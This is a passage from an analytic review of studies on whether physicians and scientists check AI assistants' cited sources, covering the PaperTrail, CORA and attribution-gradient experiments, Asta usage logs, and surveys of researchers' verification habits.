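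With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more also edited less (r = 0.57). With PaperTrail, this relationship almost disappeared (r = 0.06). People may have begun to judge individual claims instead of relying on their general trust in the model, which would be an improvement. But they may also have edited more erratically because they were struggling with the interface, and the difference between the two correlations is only borderline significant.

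### Why the doubts may not have reached the draft

More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, a suggested 20 minutes per draft. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The limit helps explain why people left most of each draft alone. But it applied to both interfaces, so it explains the lack of a difference between them only if PaperTrail took up more of the time.

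PaperTrail may well have done so. It took about 90 seconds to answer a question, mainly because it made several requests to the model in sequence. Participants sent about four messages each, so they could have spent six of their 20 minutes waiting. The true figure was probably lower, since the interface also offered prepared questions whose stored answers appeared immediately.

The evidence on effort is mixed. Participants complained of a cluttered screen, and some of its windows showed only a line or two of text at a time. Yet they reported almost the same workload with both interfaces. Perhaps they put in about as much effort as they were willing to and ignored whatever part of the display required more.

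Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that people may have left text unedited because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of problems. Relying on the warnings could be sensible if they were reliable, but edit distance can't distinguish this from blind acceptance.

Finally, they suggest that PaperTrail raised trust in some people and lowered it in others. The published test result implies that individual changes in trust had a standard deviation of about 1.05 points. If the changes were normally distributed, about three people in ten trusted the model more with PaperTrail. Some of this variation must come from differences between the drafts, because each person edited a different one with each interface. Reliance scores were also more spread out with PaperTrail (a standard deviation of 0.29, against 0.21), as expected if some people edited more and others less, but this too could be chance.

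The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study because they had rushed through without using the features, entered gibberish, or reported that delays kept them from engaging with the information. Those exclusions make sense in a test of how PaperTrail affects people who use it. But a laboratory that installed such a tool would also have people who gave up on it, so the experiment probably overstates how much a typical group would engage.

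### Physicians' decisions with CORA

CORA answers questions using passages it retrieves from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, each physician first answered a multiple-choice question alone. The physician then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed the original choice. The questions came from medical exams, so the researchers knew the right answers.

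The wrong answers came from CORA and were not planted by the researchers, which avoids one weakness of the experiments on extracted facts. But the sample included only questions from the 45.5% of the full set for which CORA had rated its evidence sufficient, so it probably leaves out many of the searches that went badly.

Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

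RAIR and RSR separate useful from harmful switching. In the 171 cases where physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer 110 times, for a RAIR of 64.3%. In the 48 cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept the right answer 31 times, for an RSR of 64.6%.

These counts also imply that CORA by itself was right in 644 of 736 cases. It was right in 473 of the 521 cases in which the physicians' first answers were right, and in 171 cases in which those first answers were wrong.

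| Way of deciding | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 (82.6%) |
| Always accepting CORA's answer | 644 (87.5%) |
| Choosing correctly whenever either was right | 692 (94.0%) |

Physicians kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA's was right, and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. Under-reliance therefore led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did, and physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of CORA's answers. This doesn't mean they should have, since a physician who abandons a right answer may harm a patient.

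The other 6 of the 23 harmful changes must have happened when CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer. A passage that seemed to contradict the correct answer may have caused some of them.

### When a wrong answer has a convincing citation

Chanda and colleagues then divided the same cases by whether the physician had judged at least one citation supportive.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
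|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted wrong advice when no citation seemed to support it, but they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where one did.

The table also shows that once a citation had passed their check, physicians could barely tell right advice from wrong. When the citation looked supportive, they followed right advice 76.9% of the time and wrong advice 65.2% of the time, a ratio of 1.18. For the other answers, the rates were 34.0% and 8.0%, a ratio of 4.25.

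Physicians were still usually better off following advice when its citation looked supportive. In the 144 such cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right 121 times. If physicians had never switched to CORA's answer in these cases, they would have avoided 15 errors but missed 93 corrections.

These errors are dangerous because checking the source, as guides to these tools recommend, doesn't catch them. Readers who find nothing relevant in the source are warned that something may be wrong, but those who find a passage that seems to fit become more confident in a wrong answer, and checking more citations of the same kind won't help.

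A case in Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, shows how a genuine, relevant citation could mislead a physician. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma has a very fast heartbeat. The standard first treatment is adenosine, but it can dangerously narrow the airways of someone with asthma, so the right drug is verapamil. Suppose an assistant recommended adenosine and cited a guideline that names it as the first choice. A physician who had correctly chosen verapamil might well reconsider.

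Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. They are right that no passage could show that this patient should receive adenosine. But a passage can fully support the general statement behind a wrong recommendation, and readers will find this problem harder to notice than a passage about the wrong drug. Better retrieval could therefore have a drawback. If wrong answers more often came with passages on the right disease and drug, physicians would lose the warning that helped them in 23 of 25 cases.

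### What CORA can't establish

The physicians themselves judged whether citations supported CORA's answer, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive ones. Physicians saw the answer before rating a passage and might already have been leaning towards it. This could have led them to read an ambiguous passage generously, and the rating would then partly reflect the decision to switch rather than cause it. The researchers told physicians to rate support regardless of whether they thought CORA was right, but people may not be able to separate the two judgments.

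The two resistance rates also come from only 23 and 25 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 17–53% and 79–100%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain.

No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the accuracy gain could have come from the answers alone. The experiment therefore can't show whether displaying sources helped or harmed physicians overall. Reconsidering the question could also have improved accuracy, but the counts suggest that it did little by itself. All 110 corrections came when CORA was right. In the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no physician switched to the right answer, though CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged them.

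A trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* fills one of these gaps by randomising whether the advice was correct. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Wrong advice therefore worsened the reasoning of trained physicians, but the trial doesn't show what citations add to the effect.

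To find that out, an experiment would have to vary both whether the answer is right and which passages appear with it. Chanda and colleagues propose showing right and wrong answers with supporting passages, passages that only match the topic, contradicting passages, or no passages.

### Opening citations step by step

Kambhamettu and colleagues started from an existing research assistant, OpenSciLM, which answers questions using 45 million open-access papers. In a sample of 108 cited claims from its answers, the attached sources fully supported 32% and gave no support to 45%. But 72% of the claims had at least partial support somewhere among all the papers cited in the same answer, so readers could often find better evidence by checking the other cited papers.

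Their display, which they call attribution gradients, lets readers do this in stages:

1. The reader clicks on a sentence, and the display splits it into separate claims.
2. Clicking on a claim brings up excerpts from the cited papers, coloured by whether they support or contradict it. The colours also distinguish papers that present their own evidence from papers that only cite someone else's.
3. Clicking on an excerpt opens the paper beside the answer, with the passage highlighted and a short note on how it relates to the claim.
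4. If the excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can often open excerpts from that paper too.

Of the 20 participants, 11 were doctoral students, eight were master's students and one was a research associate. Most had taken a course in AI or language processing. The researchers asked them to revise two answers on that subject by correcting and expanding one paragraph of each, as if preparing it for a colleague.

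Each participant used attribution gradients for one answer and an alternative set of tools for the other. The alternative had ordinary citations with previews, a chatbot (ChatDOC) that answered questions about the cited papers, and a table from Elicit that summarised the papers' methods and findings.

| | Citations, ChatDOC and Elicit | Attribution gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for the revised text (1–5) | 2.35 | 3.65 |
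| Facts added | 3.25 | 4.40 |
| People who added a false statement | 5 | 0 |
| Papers opened | 1.29 | 4.47 |
| Median time per visit to a paper | 57 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Passages copied word for word, in total | 33 | 9 |

An expert outside the research team graded the texts without knowing which tool had produced each one. One of the researchers, also blinded, gave similar grades (2.6 and 3.9). The difference in false statements falls just short of statistical significance (exact test, p = 0.06), but it favors the same tool as the grades do.

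This is better evidence of changed work than the PaperTrail experiment provides, because judges read the resulting texts, but it doesn't show that people caught more of the assistant's errors. The task rewarded added detail, and the excerpts in the display contained plenty of it. The judges also graded the texts relative to one another, so a score of 3.65 doesn't measure how accurate a text was.

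The published figures on corrections don't agree. The outside judge found corrections only in texts written with attribution gradients. These reportedly equalled 7% of the added facts, or about 11 corrections, but the researchers recorded five in their session notes. The reported test statistic of exactly 1.00 is possible only if one participant made every correction the judge counted. Whatever the true number, the difference in corrections was not statistically significant.

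The coloured labels were often wrong too. For one sentence of an answer, a researcher checked all 33 excerpts that the system had labelled as direct support from a paper's own evidence. Only 6 met a strict standard for that label. Another 19 were on topic but did not precisely support the claim. The system also labelled 6 excerpts as direct contradictions, all incorrectly.

Seven participants noticed a wrong label, and no participant added a false statement while using the display. Kambhamettu and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of excerpts helped people more than the accuracy of the labels, which seems right for this task. CORA's results suggest that in other tasks, an excerpt that matches the topic but not the claim may lead a reader to accept a wrong answer. Kambhamettu and colleagues' system marked such excerpts as direct support, but their experiment couldn't detect this effect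 because it had no planted errors and didn't record which claims people accepted.

### Other experiments with clinicians

Other recent studies of experts have mostly measured trust or preference, and they disagree about the direction of the effect. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in cancer care. Atomic fact-checking splits an answer into small claims and checks each one, much as PaperTrail does. It raised trust in this trial, whereas PaperTrail lowered it.

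The two results could both be correct, because a claim-by-claim display should raise trust when it shows that most claims are sound and lower it when it flags many as problematic.

Some studies compare assistants that differ in more than source display, so they can't isolate its effect. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, an assistant that shows references and previews of the source text. They preferred UroBot for trust and rated its sources as easier to verify (84% against 35%). But UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% against 50%), so the urologists may have been responding to better answers.

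The study by Yan and colleagues has the same problem. Three physicians judged AI output on 315 cases, and in 84% of them they preferred the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model when it could search and use other tools. The physicians could see those steps, but tools change the answer as well as what is displayed. In the asthma case, a search led the model to replace adenosine with verapamil.

Yan and colleagues also measured what they call behavioural trust by asking the physicians to rank three models' recommendations by how willing they would be to adopt them. The ranking measures stated willingness rather than actual decisions. They counted ranking a wrong recommendation first as over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank one first even if all three were wrong. The study found that some over-reliance remained, but this method probably exaggerates it.

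Clinicians' confidence can also rise without much understanding. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave physicians an AI model's predictions for 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with information on how the model had been validated. The physicians rated the model as more reliable after seeing this information, but most could not describe the validation.

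In *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration*, Li, Hall and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians preparing cases for tumor boards, meetings where specialists agree on cancer treatment. The clinicians used a general assistant and one built for the task. Source links and a visible record of the software's steps did not make their trust match what the systems could do.

### What makes a display change the work

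PaperTrail and attribution gradients both split answers into claims, match them to papers and colour the results, and participants in both experiments revised AI-written text. Yet only attribution gradients clearly affected the revised texts. Some of this difference may come from measurement, since the PaperTrail experiment used edit distance and the other used expert graders. Expert graders might have found that PaperTrail improved the texts too, and an effect of attribution gradients might not have shown up in edit distance.

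The tasks also differed. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave people one paragraph, because participants in early trials had found a whole answer overwhelming, and prepared all the excerpts in advance so nobody had to wait. An experimenter also joined by video call. The NASA researchers worked alone on a full draft, with a slow system and unfamiliar papers.

A more general explanation is that displays change users' work when they make it easy to act on a doubt as well as to have one. A red card in PaperTrail shows that something is missing, but the user must still decide whether it matters, find the right place in the draft and write a sentence. Attribution gradients put a usable excerpt next to the claim and open the paper at the right passage. In the CORA experiment, physicians could act on a doubt with a single click because they already had another answer to return to.

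This explanation fits all three results, but none of the experiments tested it. A test could give two groups the same PaperTrail warnings and let only one group insert an omitted claim or delete an unsupported one with a click. If that group edited more, the effort of making changes would be a better explanation than a lack of concern.

Making it easier for users to act also has risks. Physicians in the CORA study readily changed their answers, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse. If one-click editing relied on labels as inaccurate as those in attribution gradients, users could quickly delete sound claims and insert irrelevant ones.

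Requiring users to check sources may also matter. Physicians could not continue until they had rated every passage CORA cited, and the system highlighted the relevant sentences. Members of the public who could choose whether to open sources usually didn't. The CORA results therefore show what happens when experts read the evidence. An assistant that only offers the evidence would probably have smaller effects, both good and bad, on experts' decisions.

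### From physicians to researchers

Physicians resemble scientists more than members of the public do because they have specialist training, read technical evidence, and make mistakes that have consequences. If physicians accept a passage because it concerns the right disease and drug, biologists could well accept one because it concerns the right gene and tissue.

The main difference is that the physicians had an answer before they saw CORA's. They were right 71% of the time unaided, and the 92% resistance rate applies only to cases where they were already right. Scientists often ask an assistant because they have no answer yet, which leaves them without an alternative when the citations look weak and with less reason to be suspicious when they look strong. They may therefore be more vulnerable on unfamiliar topics than CORA's figures suggest.

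Research questions also have less settled answers than exam questions, which have one best option. CORA searched guidelines and a textbook, which are supposed to reflect current consensus. Wrong answers could more often come with convincing citations when a tool searches the research literature, where a passage may come from a weak or outdated study.

Tests of the software itself also suggest that newer material is harder. With CORA's retrieval, GPT-5 correctly answered 93.0% of the exam questions and 80.5% of open-ended questions based on case reports published after its training. The two formats are not directly comparable, but a research assistant's users are more likely to ask about recent papers than about textbook cases. Retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on the new case reports and 0.3 points on the exam questions, so the retrieved text matters more for new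 findings.

Scientists, however, usually have options that CORA's physicians lacked. The researchers told the physicians not to consult colleagues or other sources, and hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so that they would judge only the text. A scientist can see which journal and authors a claim comes from, look for a contrary study, ask a colleague or wait a day. Scientists could use these options to catch some of the errors they would miss by reading a single supportive passage, provided that the passage hasn't already persuaded them to stop looking.

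## Usage logs, interviews and surveys of working researchers

Companies that run AI assistants record what scientists click and type, and several groups have interviewed or surveyed scientists about how they check answers. This evidence comes closer to real research than the experiments do, because scientists at work choose their own questions and don't have to look at the sources, whereas CORA's physicians had to rate every cited passage before they could continue. But nobody graded the answers these scientists received, so the evidence can't show directly how often they accepted wrong ones.

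### What Asta's users opened

Haddad and colleagues released what they believe is the first public log from an AI research tool. It covers 258,935 queries and 432,059 recorded actions from February to August 2025, from Asta users who had agreed to share them. The queries went to two tools. The paper finder returns a ranked list of papers, each with a generated summary of why it is relevant. The question-answering tool writes a report in sections. Each citation opens an evidence card that links to the paper's page on Semantic Scholar, Ai2's academic search engine.

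The rate at which users of the question-answering tool opened cited evidence rose by 27% between their first and fourth queries. In the paper finder, clicks through to papers fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues interpret this as users of the first tool discovering that they could verify claims, and users of the paper finder learning to get what they needed from the list.

Percentage changes like these mean little without the starting rates. A 27% rise could take the share of reports with an opened evidence card from 4% to 5%, or from 40% to 51%. The paper shows this rate only as a curve, without stating the numbers, but it does give some other absolute rates:

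| Action | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Opened at least one paper's page from the paper finder | At least 15% of result lists |
| Opened at least one paper's page from a question-answering report | 5.5% of reports that a language model judged good, 3.9% of those it judged poor |
| Rated a report with a thumbs up or down | Fewer than 2% of reports |
| Went back to an earlier report at least once | 50.5% of question-answering users, 42.1% of paper-finder users |

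The two rates for question-answering reports come from a sample of about 10,000 and combine to 5.3%. Users had little time to check citations in one sitting. The median session with this tool lasted eight minutes, and the tool typically took about two minutes to write a report. At one minute per citation, users could check six of the dozens of citations in a typical report in the remaining six minutes. Some users may have checked citations later, since half went back to a report, typically after about four hours.

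The layout also matters because the tool shows only a one-sentence summary of each section until the user expands it. The citations are in the hidden text, so someone who reads only the summaries never sees one to click on.

A low click rate doesn't prove that users accepted the reports blindly. Users may be able to settle a question from the excerpts on a card without opening the paper's page, and many claims in a report are of no use to the person who asked for it.

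### Why a click is not a check

Haddad and colleagues use link clicks as a measure of success because users who click are more likely to return. This makes sense if clicks show interest. If users clicked mainly to check doubtful claims, we might expect more clicks on poor reports, but those reports received fewer. The comparison is rough because the language model used to rate quality rated 22 of the 38 reports that users had marked with a thumbs down as good.

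Changes in click rates may also come from changes in what people ask. Broad exploration of a topic fell from 61% of first queries to 53% of queries after the tenth, while requests for a source to support a particular claim rose from 6% to 10%. People who ask for a source have a reason to open one whether or not they doubt the assistant.

Users who stay may also differ from those who leave. The median user of each tool made two queries, so at least half never made a fourth. If half of all users open evidence in 8% of their reports and leave before a fourth query, while the other half open it in 14% and stay, the average rises from 11% at the first query to 14% at the fourth. That is a 27% increase, even though nobody has changed their habits. Haddad and colleagues followed the same users over time when comparing query types, but it isn't clear whether their click figures exclude people who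 stopped early.

This effect may be present in the logs, because first-time users who took no action on their results were the least likely to return, so the users who remained would have been more active from the start. But it can't explain the fall in the rate of clicking on links in the paper finder. People who click on links are more likely to return, so losing the users who left early should have raised the rate. The fall therefore probably reflects a real change in how people used the list or in what they asked.

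Experienced users may have learned that the generated summaries are usually accurate and stopped opening papers they didn't need. Or they may have become complacent, like the participants in the study by Irons and colleagues who accepted most of the wrong answers when they had a model's explanation instead of the source text. To tell which, researchers would have to find out how often the summaries were wrong and whether users noticed.

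People whose first query ended in an error are underrepresented among experienced users. Only 10% of them came back, compared with 53% of those whose first query succeeded. Return rates were also higher after reports that the language model rated good (62.3%) than after those it rated poor (54.7%). Experienced users may therefore have seen better answers than the average user, which would justify some extra trust.

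Not all of these users were scientists doing research. In about 6% of queries to the question-answering tool, users asked it to draft an academic document. One user wanted a PhD proposal that would get past Turnitin, a service that checks for plagiarism and AI-written text. Someone with that goal may care more about having citations than about whether the citations support the text.

Outside researchers can check only part of this analysis. The public files include the queries, the sections users opened and the paper links they clicked. They leave out user identifiers (to protect privacy), evidence clicks and the text of the reports, so researchers can't use them to recalculate the 27% rise or see whether users checked the claims that most needed checking.

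### What counts as following up

In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up after about a third of their requests, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that the scientists remain involved in the work they delegate.

A follow-up is a message that asks ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. If ChatGPT recommended weekly mosquito trapping, "Are you sure about weekly?" would count, but so would "Make the second paragraph shorter". Opening the cited trial, rerunning an analysis or asking a colleague would not, because none of these is a message to ChatGPT. A count of follow-ups therefore includes many messages that aren't checks and misses the checks that are most independent of ChatGPT.

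The breakdown by activity suggests that some follow-ups had little to do with accuracy. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a summary of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%, compared with 34% for research software and for analysing evidence and theory. Writers often ask for changes of tone, length or order in text that contains no errors.

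Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more scientific expertise, which is better evidence of calibration. If ChatGPT makes more mistakes on those requests, a well-calibrated user would behave in roughly this way. But an answer to an expert question is also harder to understand and more likely to need adjusting to the scientist's exact problem, even when it is right. The researchers would need to know which answers were wrong to separate these explanations.

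Even a follow-up that asks for a check may achieve little, because it goes to the same model that wrote the answer. Unless the model finds new evidence, it may repeat and justify its mistake. A scientist who asks "Are you sure?" and gets a confident yes might become more certain of a wrong answer.

许 (2026) reported other limits of the study in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, for the newspaper *China Science Daily*. Software sorted the messages and no person read them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check the labels by hand. The participants were also interested in AI. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* invites researchers at selected universities to apply for the free accounts and explain how they intend to use them. In a survey of 251 participants, 98% of those who answered the question expected AI to speed up discovery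 in their field. Enthusiasts might check the tool's answers less because they trust it more, or check them better because they know how it fails.

Each company has studied the use of its own product. Ai2 analysed Asta, OpenAI analysed ChatGPT, Google analysed Gemini, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. This is hard to avoid because the companies hold the records, but it also leaves them to interpret those records, and they can easily read ambiguous behaviour favourably. Haddad and colleagues, for example, explained more clicks in one Asta tool as verification and fewer clicks in the other as a sign that the interface gave users enough context. Both explanations may be right, but used together they would allow a favourable interpretation of almost any trend.

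### Where researchers direct their doubts

A log can't show why someone opened or ignored a source. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they worked, to observe their judgements as they made them. Most were doctoral students, and many had started their doctorates before AI tools were widely available.

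Each video session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Participants started with a paper close to their own field and looked for related work with Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks and similarity of meaning. They then used Elicit to explore one line of research, suggest questions for a new study and generate summaries, which they assessed and corrected.

Gautam and Choi found that a confident tone misrepresented the answers' uncertainty, which made it harder for researchers to tell which answers needed the most scrutiny. This fits the experiments on wording, where readers judged an answer partly by how sure it sounded.

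Suppose that 10% of an assistant's claims are wrong, that checking a claim takes five minutes, and that a check catches 80% of errors. A researcher who picks claims at random will spend about 63 minutes for each error caught (5 ÷ 0.08). If the assistant's wording pointed to a group of claims of which 30% were wrong, checking that group would take about 21 minutes per error caught (5 ÷ 0.24). In this hypothetical example, wording every claim with the same confidence roughly triples the time needed to catch an error, even though the number of errors is the same.

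The participants also had trouble telling where claims came from, because they couldn't see how the tools had retrieved sources and put the text together. A list of references helps only partly, because it omits papers the tool searched and rejected.

Gautam and Choi describe researchers' trust as fragile, context-dependent and easily lost. Trust that falls quickly can still be well calibrated. If one of the first two answers someone sees is wrong, they have good reason to think much less of the tool, whereas one wrong answer in a hundred should hardly matter. The median Asta user made only two queries, so many people judge these tools on very little evidence.

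Participants developed their own strategies to make up for these problems, but Gautam and Choi conclude that these strategies often added to the mental work of research.

The study helps identify what worries researchers, but it can't show how often they check in private. Participants worked on set tasks and explained themselves to an observer. Being watched may have led them to check more than usual, as it may have in the video calls by Kim and colleagues. It may also have led them to voice doubts they would otherwise ignore.

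### Familiar names and original papers

When researchers can't see how an assistant chose its sources, they may be tempted to rely on familiar authors as a shortcut. This has some basis, because a scientist may know from experience that one group runs careful trials and another often overstates its results.

An author's reputation can help a reader judge a paper, but it doesn't show whether the assistant reported the paper correctly. A famous author's paper can be on topic and still not contain the claim the assistant cites it for. Many of the pages in the audit by Onweller and colleagues were on topic but did not contain the claim.

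Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims and 80 are right. It cites well-known authors for 60% of the right claims and 50% of the wrong ones, or 48 right claims and 10 wrong ones. A claim that cites a well-known author is therefore about 83% likely to be right, hardly better than the 80% for all claims. Such a citation would be strong evidence that a claim is right only if the assistant cited well-known authors much less often for wrong claims than for right ones. Nobody seems to have measured this difference for research assistants.

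A specialist can learn more from the names missing from an answer's citations than from the names included. For example, if an answer on dengue surveillance cites none of the groups that have led the field for a decade, the search has probably missed something important.

Judging papers by familiar author names fails in two situations where scientists need help. Outside their own field, they may recognise only a few famous names, or none. A contrary result may also come from a new or little-known group, so a reader who favours familiar authors could dismiss the study that should change the conclusion. It is sensible to use familiar names to choose what to read first, but they are a poor reason to accept a claim without reading the paper.

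Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Several said they checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

Researchers can open the cited papers to check whether they support the assistant's claims, but finding a contrary study that the assistant missed takes a separate search, preferably one worded to look for contrary results.

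In Asta's logs, users themselves sometimes appear to ask for one-sided evidence. One user asked for literature "to prove" that the protein BAK is found mainly on the outer membrane of mitochondria. Another wanted to prove that a larger brainwave signal may be due to higher mental load. Requests for a source to support a given claim made up 5.7% of queries to the question-answering tool and 7.7% of those to the paper finder.

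Many of these requests are harmless, since authors often know that a statement is true and just need a reference for it. But an assistant that follows such a request literally will look for supporting papers whether or not the claim is true. Showing only these papers' passages, even if they are genuine and relevant, would then make the claim look better supported than it is in the literature. Asking "What is the evidence for and against this?" would be safer, and a tool could suggest that wording when it recognises this kind of request.

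Ai2 also found that scientists meant several things by trust, and it groups their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A medical researcher might believe everything an assistant writes and still reasonably refuse to give it patient records. A survey that measures only whether scientists "trust AI" combines all these concerns in one number, which may help explain why Elsevier found far more researchers using AI than trusting it.

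### The time that checking takes

According to 智东西, 45.4% of respondents to OpenAI's survey named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, making it the most common complaint. The survey covered all kinds of research work, including coding, so the figure isn't specific to literature reviews.

For the Google study *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million Gemini interactions, an inventory of specialised scientific models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week on average. They also reported that they spent substantial time verifying AI output, that demand for verification was strong and that the backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to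 later ones.

Literature reviews could follow the same pattern. Suppose a review takes ten hours, eight to find the papers and draft the text and two to check it. An assistant cuts the eight hours to one, but checking now takes three because the scientist no longer learns what the papers contain while writing. The total falls to four hours, three quarters of it checking. Cutting the checks to one hour would halve that total. As assistants get better at drafting, scientists can save a larger share of their remaining time by skipping checks.

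Estimates of time saved can hide a lack of checking. OpenAI asked scientists how long their work would take without AI at the same quality, and they estimated about 1.9 times as long. In principle, that comparison includes the time they spend checking. But unnoticed errors take no time to correct, so a scientist who checks nothing could sincerely report the largest saving. 许 also quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts these estimates because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

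Scientists may want better verification tools because they already check carefully and find it slow, or because they don't have time to check and know that they should. Both groups might give the same answer in a survey, but they would rely on the assistant very differently.

Google's respondents also said that AI gave them more insights from other fields. If scientists increasingly use assistants for subjects they don't know well, checking the answers may become both harder and more important.

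### What researchers say and what they do

Nearly all of the AI users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they verify chatbot answers at least some of the time. Asta's users opened a paper's page from only about 5% of question-answering reports. The two populations differ, but even within one population these findings would conflict less than they seem to. If every user had a 5.3% chance of opening a paper's page from each report, about two thirds would have done so at least once after 20 reports, and all of those users could truthfully say they check sometimes. A more useful survey question would be "How many of the last ten answers did you check, and how?"

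People may also describe their habits as more careful than they are, particularly when professional rules are involved. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or ban AI in peer review. Some of the manuscripts may have been the scientists' own. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, says few authors declare their use of AI in writing, even though most journals allow declared use. Scientists interviewed about responsible research have a similar reason to mention the papers they opened but not those they skipped.

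Researchers may sincerely doubt an AI tool without changing how they work with it. In the PaperTrail experiment, researchers trusted the model less when they saw the detailed display, but they edited its drafts about as much. Participants expressed many doubts about AI in Ai2's interviews and in the sessions run by Gautam and Choi, but neither source shows how often those doubts led someone to reject a wrong claim.

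| Evidence | What it records | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Asta's logs | Links and sections that users opened | Whether the claims were right, and whether users accepted them |
| OpenAI's follow-up rate | Requests to clarify, check or revise | Whether the first answer was wrong, and what scientists checked elsewhere |
| Think-aloud sessions | Reasons that researchers gave while working | What they do unobserved, and how many errors they missed |
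| Interviews and surveys | Habits and worries that scientists remember | Errors that they never noticed |

The last gap is the most serious for measuring over-reliance, because a scientist who has accepted a wrong answer usually doesn't know it. Asking more scientists the same questions won't fix this. Under-reliance is nearly as hard to report, since scientists who reject a right answer seldom find out it was right.

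A company could combine its logs with expert grading to measure whether users check wrong claims more often than right ones, and which claims they later use. With users' permission, Ai2 could sample claims from real reports, have specialists judge whether each was right, and compare how often users opened the evidence for right and wrong claims. If users opened the evidence for 6% of the claims in each group, their checks wouldn't be aimed at the errors, however fast the click rate was rising. A few weeks later, Ai2 could ask the same users which of those claims they had used in their work and which they had rejected.
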